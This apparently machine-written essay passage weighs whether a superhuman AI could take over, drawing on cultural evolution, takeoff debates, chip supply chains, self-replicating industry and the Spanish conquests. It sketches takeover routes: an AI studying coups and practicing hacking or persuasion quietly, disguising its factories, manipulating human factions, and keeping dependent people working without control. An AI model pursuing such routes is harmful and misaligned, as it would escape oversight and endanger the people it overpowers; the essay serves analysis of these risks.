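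These numbers illustrate how the formula behaves and are not a forecast. Henrich meant the formula to describe people copying a craft, and it leaves out several things that would matter for an AI.

β measures how much learners' results vary, not how intelligent they are. A mind that could work out which changes would help before trying them would, on average, do better than the model it copied. Its α, the typical learner's shortfall, would then be negative, and it could improve without a population. The formula also counts one attempt per learner, so an AI that made a thousand varied attempts and kept the best would in effect be a population of a thousand.

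The formula also doesn't include how long a generation lasts. If a human generation takes 25 years, a lone learner that had an ordinary β and kept everything it learned could match the gain of 8 billion people by completing a round of learning about every seven months.

Other omissions from the formula favor the crowd. The formula follows only one skill, while a civilization practices an enormous number at the same time, and people often make progress by combining skills from different trades. Learners also have to find out whether each attempt worked. If that takes 20 years, as it might with a diet or a marriage rule, a faster learner gains very little.

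### Was culture a one-time jump?

Some people in online debates about AI accept that humans rose suddenly by evolutionary standards, but argue that nothing similar can happen again. Before cumulative culture, each animal's discoveries largely died with it. Once humans could pass theirs on, knowledge kept growing. Starting to accumulate knowledge was a much bigger change than accumulating it slightly faster would be. The first humans had no civilization to join, so they built one. An AI that learns a little better than people would join the one we have, much as a brilliant professor or a very cheap worker does, and would speed up the economy without becoming a rival to it.

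Quintin Pope makes a related argument about computing power in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* A "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in what AI systems can do. Animals learn a vast amount during their lives, but nearly all of it used to be lost when they died. Culture let humans start keeping that learning, and Pope estimates the gain from this untapped resource at roughly a billionfold. He argues that AI developers have no comparable resource. Each leading model uses several times as much computing power as the one before, so even if developers could reuse everything that earlier models had learned, the gain would be far smaller.

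If an AI is only slightly better than people, the argument from the one-time jump is strong. It has little bearing on an AI that is far better, or one that thinks a thousand times faster and can copy itself. Human culture is also still inefficient. Experts retire and die, every child starts from nothing, and people can read only a tiny fraction of what others have written. Removing those limits could cause another jump.

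Pope's argument has two further difficulties. First, many animals already pass on some of what they learn, so it is unclear how much of the reserve was untouched. Second, today's AI agents are wasteful in a somewhat similar way, because they lose most of what they work out on the job, apart from what they save in notes. If developers found a good way to keep it, they might release another such reserve, though nobody knows how large.

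### Does every mind have to learn by trial and error?

*Limits to Learning* gives the objectors' best reply. It attributes AlphaGo Zero's rapid success to the virtually unlimited data it generated by playing against itself. In most other areas, the data come from the world, and a larger or faster brain cannot replace them. The essay illustrates this with a choice between having an IQ of 200 and having immediate access to every research paper of the next fifty years.

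The essay then applies this to takeover. It argues that an AI would have to learn by trying, because nobody has experience of taking over the world and reality is full of details that no plan anticipates. The AI's early failures would be obvious enough for people to respond, and its makers would get further chances to correct it, as the makers of other technologies have.

The essay goes too far when it describes the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees as "small to none," which the experiments with children and apes contradict. Its question about research papers also supports its case less than it seems to. Those papers are valuable because of the work someone will have done to produce them, and a much more able researcher might do that work in less than fifty years.

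But the main point holds. *From AGI to ASI*, which is much more optimistic about AI's abilities, agrees that there is a limit to how much any system can learn from a given amount of data. Yudkowsky also agrees that some experience is always necessary. But he argues that needing some experience doesn't mean needing a lot, and that the objectors haven't shown that getting enough would take an AI decades instead of days.

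An AI could learn a good deal about how to take over without attracting attention. It could read histories of hundreds of coups, frauds and conquests, including many that failed, and practice persuasion or hacking on a small scale first. It would be harder to learn how governments and companies would react to an AI they had begun to fear, since no history covers that. One early mistake might alert them, so people would have a real chance of noticing a takeover attempt, though they could still miss it.

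### Slow or fast takeoff from the same history

Researchers use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People have cited human evolution as evidence for both slow and fast takeoff.

Those who expect a slow takeoff note that people had modern brains long before they had farms or science. They infer that an AI as intelligent as a person, or somewhat more intelligent, should also need time to become powerful. Those who expect a fast takeoff note that humans and chimpanzees have very similar genes, yet only humans have built rockets. Yudkowsky adds that our ancestors' brains kept growing over millions of years despite the disadvantages of larger brains, and infers that each increase brought more benefit than the last.

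The cultural account leaves open whether a single AI could take over, and it also seems to give a reason to expect sudden progress. In the model of the cultural brain hypothesis, brains and culture start to drive each other's growth only once conditions are right, so a small improvement in copying can set off a very large change. Some readers of Henrich also see a warning in his examples of customs that people follow without knowing why they work. An AI could work out which traditions are useful and why, these readers argue, and people would then be vulnerable to a system that understood their practices better than they did.

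A process can also be gradual, in the sense that it takes many steps, and still move too fast for people to keep up with. Humans needed about 2,000 generations to get from their first settlements outside Africa to the present, which is very quick for evolution but very slow by a technology company's standards. The Claude agents that worked on sycophancy and deception completed a round of research roughly every hour and a half, so 2,000 rounds would take them about four months. A round of training a small language model does teach much less about the world than a human generation's experience.

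Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, has a different reason to expect gradual progress, quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or culture, so it may have left simple improvements in those abilities unused, and humans gained a great deal once selection began to favor those abilities. AI developers are always looking for useful abilities, so they should make such improvements as they become possible. But developers can overlook things too, and they don't always know which abilities will matter. The same article points out that Christiano's gradual takeoff is still much faster than most people outside this debate expect, and says that settling the dispute probably wouldn't change AI safety work much.

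Most of these writers could accept that culture made humans dominant and still disagree about AI. They disagree about the third step of the objection because they differ on why humans needed culture. If culture was mainly a way around small brains, short lives and slow speech, a mind without those limits needs much less of it. If it was mainly a way to collect the results of many trials in the world, any mind needs those results, whether from other people's records or from its own experiments.

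Both were surely true of humans, in proportions that vary by subject. AI's recent success in mathematics fits the first explanation, since a mathematician can check a proof without waiting for the results of an experiment. We can't infer the proportions for an AI from human evolution. We would learn more by watching how quickly AI systems improve at work where results take a long time, such as growing crops or treating chronic disease.

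## Would a superhuman AI first need its own industry and institutions?

An AI that had learned everything people ever wrote would still not own a mine, a factory or a power station. It would run on chips that eventually fail, in buildings that need electricity, cooling and repairs, and people now provide all of these. The AI would have to replace human industry before it could do without people, though it might gain power over them just by controlling that industry.

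### Why knowledge alone produces nothing

The physicist César Hidalgo uses the word "personbyte" for the most knowledge and know-how that one person can hold. In *Why Information Grows* (2015), he argues that making anything that requires more than one personbyte takes a team, and that the most complicated products take a network of firms. Such networks grow slowly because people have to trust each other enough to share plans and pay in advance. People also learn most trades by practice, so a country can't start making jet engines just by buying the textbooks.

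This limit matters less for an AI, because a single language model has already learned something about nearly every trade that people write about. But much industrial know-how is tacit, and much of the rest is useless without the right equipment. A machinist who knows how to cut steel to a hundredth of a millimeter still needs a lathe that precise, and somebody had to make the lathe with other precise machines.

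The Aztecs had this problem in their war with Spain. According to *Burying the White Gods* (Townsend, 2003), they quickly put captured Spanish lances to use, but they couldn't use a captured cannon because they had no ammunition for it and nobody who knew how to fire it. They sank it in a lake to keep the Spanish from getting it back.

### How companies make an advanced chip

Chips are probably the hardest thing for an AI to make for itself, and no single company makes the best ones alone. The main steps are as follows:

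1. A company such as Nvidia designs the chip with specialized software from other firms.
2. A factory called a foundry prints the design onto silicon in many layers. The leading foundry company, TSMC in Taiwan, uses printing machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. ASML depends on its own suppliers, including Zeiss in Germany for the mirrors.
3. A memory maker, such as SK Hynix or Samsung in South Korea, stacks thin layers of memory on top of each other.
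4. A packaging plant joins the memory to the processor with thousands of tiny wires.
5. A data center operator installs the finished chips and supplies power, cooling and network connections.

Foundries also need years of practice. Tiny flaws land on the silicon more or less at random, and one flaw can ruin a chip. With *D* flaws per square centimeter, the share of flawless chips is e^(−*DA*), where *A* is the chip's area in square centimeters. At 0.2 flaws per square centimeter, a figure chosen for illustration, 26 percent of 6.65-square-centimeter chips would be flawless, compared with 45 percent of 4-square-centimeter chips. Epoch AI, a research group, thinks the higher share of flawless chips is probably why the Chinese company Huawei recently shrank its processors by about that much. A foundry that halved its flaws would make 51 percent of the larger chips without flaws, but its engineers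 would have to find the causes one by one, and foundries rarely publish what they learn.

Huawei's efforts show how hard it is to catch up, even with a government's support. US export controls keep its foundry partner, SMIC, from buying the most advanced printing machines, and Epoch AI doesn't expect China to make its own before 2030. SMIC can fit about 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, and TSMC about 224 million. Memory is an even tighter constraint. Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, both of which Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in large amounts. With only Chinese-made memory, its output of computing power could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia this year, even with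 foreign parts.

Land and electricity are easier for China to provide. Builders in Inner Mongolia demolished villages to make room for a Huawei data center that has cost about $6.4 billion so far, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that its chips have the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022. It is one of the largest AI data centers in China, but has about 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

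China started with a huge electronics industry, many trained engineers and foreign chips to take apart. A newcomer without these would have much further to go. But the United States is deliberately holding China back, and Epoch AI still puts Huawei's chips only three to four years behind Nvidia's. Huawei also makes up for weak chips by linking more of them, with 384 in one system compared with Nvidia's 72. China's experience is good evidence that catching the leader is hard, but weaker evidence that a newcomer would need decades to make usable chips.

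### What happens when know-how disappears

Fogbank is the code name for a secret material in the W76, a nuclear warhead for submarine missiles. When the US government decided in 2000 to make Fogbank again, it had lost virtually all its institutional knowledge of how to do so, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. The Government Accountability Office, quoted by Fox News, found that the nuclear agency had kept few records in the 1980s and that almost all the experts had retired or left.

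Engineers rebuilt the process from what records they had, but the new material had faults. According to a Los Alamos journal, one of the original ingredients had contained an impurity that the material needed and that modern purification removed. Like manioc cooks, the people who first made the material had not known why their recipe worked. The agency eventually solved the problem, and in answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it describes the new Fogbank as at least as good as the old.

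The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that know-how of this kind is essential to nuclear weapons as a whole. In their summary for The Independent, they recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many for engineering tasks the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that if weapons designers stopped testing and retired without passing on their judgment, the world could in a limited sense uninvent the bomb.

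Fogbank supports the first part of their argument better than the second. Essential know-how disappeared, but engineers recovered it with time, money and a working chemical industry. An AI taking over a factory would have to discover many such unwritten details for itself. Once it had, it would be less likely than people to lose them, because it could copy its knowledge exactly.

### Can better reasoning replace experiments?

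Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, uses "thinkism" for the mistaken belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that a superhuman AI could not work out how cells age by reading every paper about it, because the papers don't contain enough data. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Simulations run faster than the real process only by leaving something out, so researchers still have to check them against slow experiments.

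Better reasoning can reduce the number of experiments needed, but not the time each one takes. Suppose the Fogbank engineers had known of 1,000 differences between the old process and the new one, only one of which mattered, and that each test took a month. Testing the differences one at a time would take about 500 tests on average, or more than 40 years. If they instead restored half of the differences at once, checked whether the material improved, and kept halving the list, they would need ten tests and finish in ten months. With enough equipment, they could run all 1,000 tests at the same time and finish in a month, but better reasoning couldn't reduce the time further.

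Real problems are rarely this neat, because several differences may matter together and tests can give unclear answers. But good scientists learn much more from each experiment than bad ones, and a superhuman AI should learn even more.

Kelly exaggerates when he writes that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new without a particle collider. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, which told experimenters what to look for, although they needed a collider to confirm the prediction in 2012. AlphaFold also got new results from existing data.

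Kelly's critics accept part of his argument. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies mainly to his claims about the limits of intelligence, and argues that an AI doesn't have to be perfect at everything to overcome human defenses. But it accepts that obtaining and refining raw materials might be the main limit on a young AI, because physical processes are slow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, but expects smaller gains in fields where experiments are slow or expensive, such as drug development and particle physics.

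So the two sides mostly disagree about how much slow experiments would delay an AI. The delay would depend on what the AI is trying to do. Inventing new medicines or materials would take many experiments, while buying existing machines or persuading a minister would take far fewer.

### An AI that still needs people

An AI might depend on human industry for a long time, since even China can't yet replace the whole chip supply chain. An AI that killed people or wrecked their economy too early would soon run out of spare parts and electricity. This is a stronger reason for restraint than the one Levy suggests, which is that the AI would value the variety in human thinking.

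But rulers can depend on people and still dominate them. After the conquest of Mexico, Spanish colonists relied on native people to work their farms and mines. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) describes these workers as virtual slaves, whose hunger and overwork probably left them more vulnerable to epidemics. An AI that needed people to run power stations would have to keep enough of them alive and working, but it wouldn't have to leave them in charge. People could use its dependence against it only if they noticed the danger and agreed to withhold what it needed.

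### An industry run by robots

The AI might instead build an industry that needs no people. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate that such an industry could double in size about once a year, assuming that AI does all the thinking, robots do all the physical work, and the machines are otherwise no better than today's. At that rate, automated factories that started with a thousandth of the world's present industrial capacity would match all of it in about ten years, since ten doublings are roughly a 1,000-fold increase.

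The estimate depends on whether the factories can make everything they need. Suppose they make 95 percent of their own parts and buy the other 5 percent, including advanced chips, from human firms. If the supply of those bought parts grows by 20 percent a year, it doubles every 3.8 years. The factories could grow faster than that for a while by using up stockpiles or outbidding other customers. Eventually, though, the supply of bought parts would limit their growth, and ten doublings would take 38 years instead of ten. A 1980 NASA study sketched a self-copying factory for the moon that would have its hardest parts, such as electronics, shipped from Earth.

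An AI could get around some shortages by redesigning its machines. For example, a robot arm can use older chips, which are much easier to make than the most advanced ones. Living things copy themselves from common materials in days or weeks, so physics doesn't rule out very fast growth. But nobody has yet built a factory that can copy itself, and training data for robots are still scarce.

A large robot industry would also be hard to hide. Cottier and Bye estimated the power of Huawei's data center from satellite images by counting and measuring the cooling equipment outside. Water vapor above a cooling tower and the blurred color of moving fans even showed that some of the buildings were running. An AI that built its own mines, smelters and power stations would give governments years of warning, unless the people building them thought they were for human use.

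### Working through people who already have power

An AI wouldn't have to build factories if it could get their owners to work for it. Companies already hire staff, rent computers and order parts from abroad mostly by sending messages and money. An AI with money and a few people to sign contracts could do the same, and would benefit from the trust that firms, banks and courts have built up over centuries.

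In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that very small groups have taken power in this way before. His third example is Afonso de Albuquerque, who led the Portuguese expansion in the Indian Ocean.

| | Cortés in Mexico | Pizarro in Peru | Afonso in the Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| European soldiers | about 500 at first | 168 at first | usually about 1,000 |
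| Target | Aztec Empire | Inca Empire | major trading ports |
| Local help | Tlaxcala and other city-states | Inca generals and puppet rulers | enemies of local powers |
| Epidemic | yes | yes | no |
| Period | 1519–1521 | 1532–1572 | 1506–1513 |

By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and at least 80,000 native allies. Kokotajlo argues that better weapons alone can't explain such victories, because if Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they probably would not have conquered Mexico. He thinks the Europeans were also more cunning in diplomacy and strategy because, unlike their opponents, they had experience of conquest overseas.

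He concludes that an AI could take over without godlike technology or control of most of the world's resources. It might advise one group of people, help that group defeat the others, and gradually become the real ruler. The conquerors also fought among themselves, so rivalry between AI systems would not necessarily protect people.

Kokotajlo says that he is not a historian and that three cases don't prove anything about AI. He also understates how often such expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated on the Mexican coast, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four reached Mexico alive. Florida had no empire whose capital and tribute system they could take over. If this difference mattered, a highly organized society might be easier for a small group to capture than a scattered one.

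### What historians say about the conquests

Historians give the native allies much more credit than the traditional story does. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021) that the conquest of Mexico would have been impossible without them. The people of Tlaxcala, who had resisted the Aztecs for decades, gave Cortés food, shelter and tens of thousands of seasoned warriors. Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spanish played an important but secondary part.

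The allies had their own aims and achieved some of them for a time. Tlaxcala pressed Spain to recognize it as a semi-autonomous "Indian Republic" for the rest of the sixteenth century. But Carballo explains that the two sides understood conquest differently. In Mexico, a victorious city usually taxed the people it defeated and let them run their own affairs, so the allies expected something similar, while Spain was starting to build an empire that it would rule directly. This makes the comparison with AI more worrying in one respect, because people might help an AI for their own sensible reasons, such as defeating a rival, and misjudge what it would do after they had won.

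Another common objection is that disease explains the conquests. Acuna-Soto and colleagues report that smallpox killed 5 to 8 million people in Mexico in 1519 and 1520. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* adds that the disease killed Cuitláhuac, an Aztec leader, and reached the Inca Empire before the Spanish did. Kokotajlo at first responded by limiting his claim to times of chaos, but withdrew the limit after reading three histories of the period. He seems partly right. Smallpox killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and Afonso succeeded without an epidemic. The Mexican epidemics of 1545 and 1576, which killed another 7 to 17 million people, came too late to explain the conquest. But smallpox probably made the conquest faster and easier, and an AI could not count on similar luck.

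The evidence for superior cunning is weaker. ICT, a Native American news outlet, reports that Restall rejects this explanation and instead points to disease, local political rivalries and Spanish steel. Kokotajlo repeats the story that Cortés soon took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him. Townsend doubts this because the main source is Cortés himself, who needed a legal excuse for the war. She thinks Cortés was a guest in the city for months and seized Moctezuma only in April 1520, when a rival Spanish army landed. She also thinks Moctezuma had a good reason to let the Spanish in, because he knew they usually won in open country, and heavy losses near his capital would have encouraged his subjects to rebel.

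Townsend agrees that the Spanish needed allies, but argues that technology kept those allies on their side. She counts horses, armor, ships and printed books as technology, as well as guns. Seven ships with men and supplies arrived in mid-1520 and three more in early 1521, although Kokotajlo describes the Spanish as cut off from resupply. Many allies left Cortés after one bad defeat and, by his account, came back just after another ship brought powder and crossbows. Townsend concludes that the Spanish would have won eventually, under Cortés or someone else.

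The Portuguese case is also less like a takeover than the other two. *Myths of military revolution* argues that before the Industrial Revolution, Europeans expanded by finding local allies and especially by deferring to powerful states elsewhere. Afonso captured ports but did not conquer the great empires of Asia.

The conquerors were therefore few in number, but they brought the products of a large civilization and could get more by sea. An AI has no separate civilization to supply it. It gets its knowledge and hardware from the people it would be trying to overpower, so its advantage would have to come from speed, skill and the ability to copy itself.

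This could both help and hurt the AI. Cortés had to cross an ocean and find interpreters, while companies and governments are inviting AI systems in and giving them access to their work. But while the Aztecs could not stop ships from leaving Spain, a government that noticed a takeover attempt in time could cut off an AI's electricity and chip supply, unless it had become too dependent on the AI to do so.
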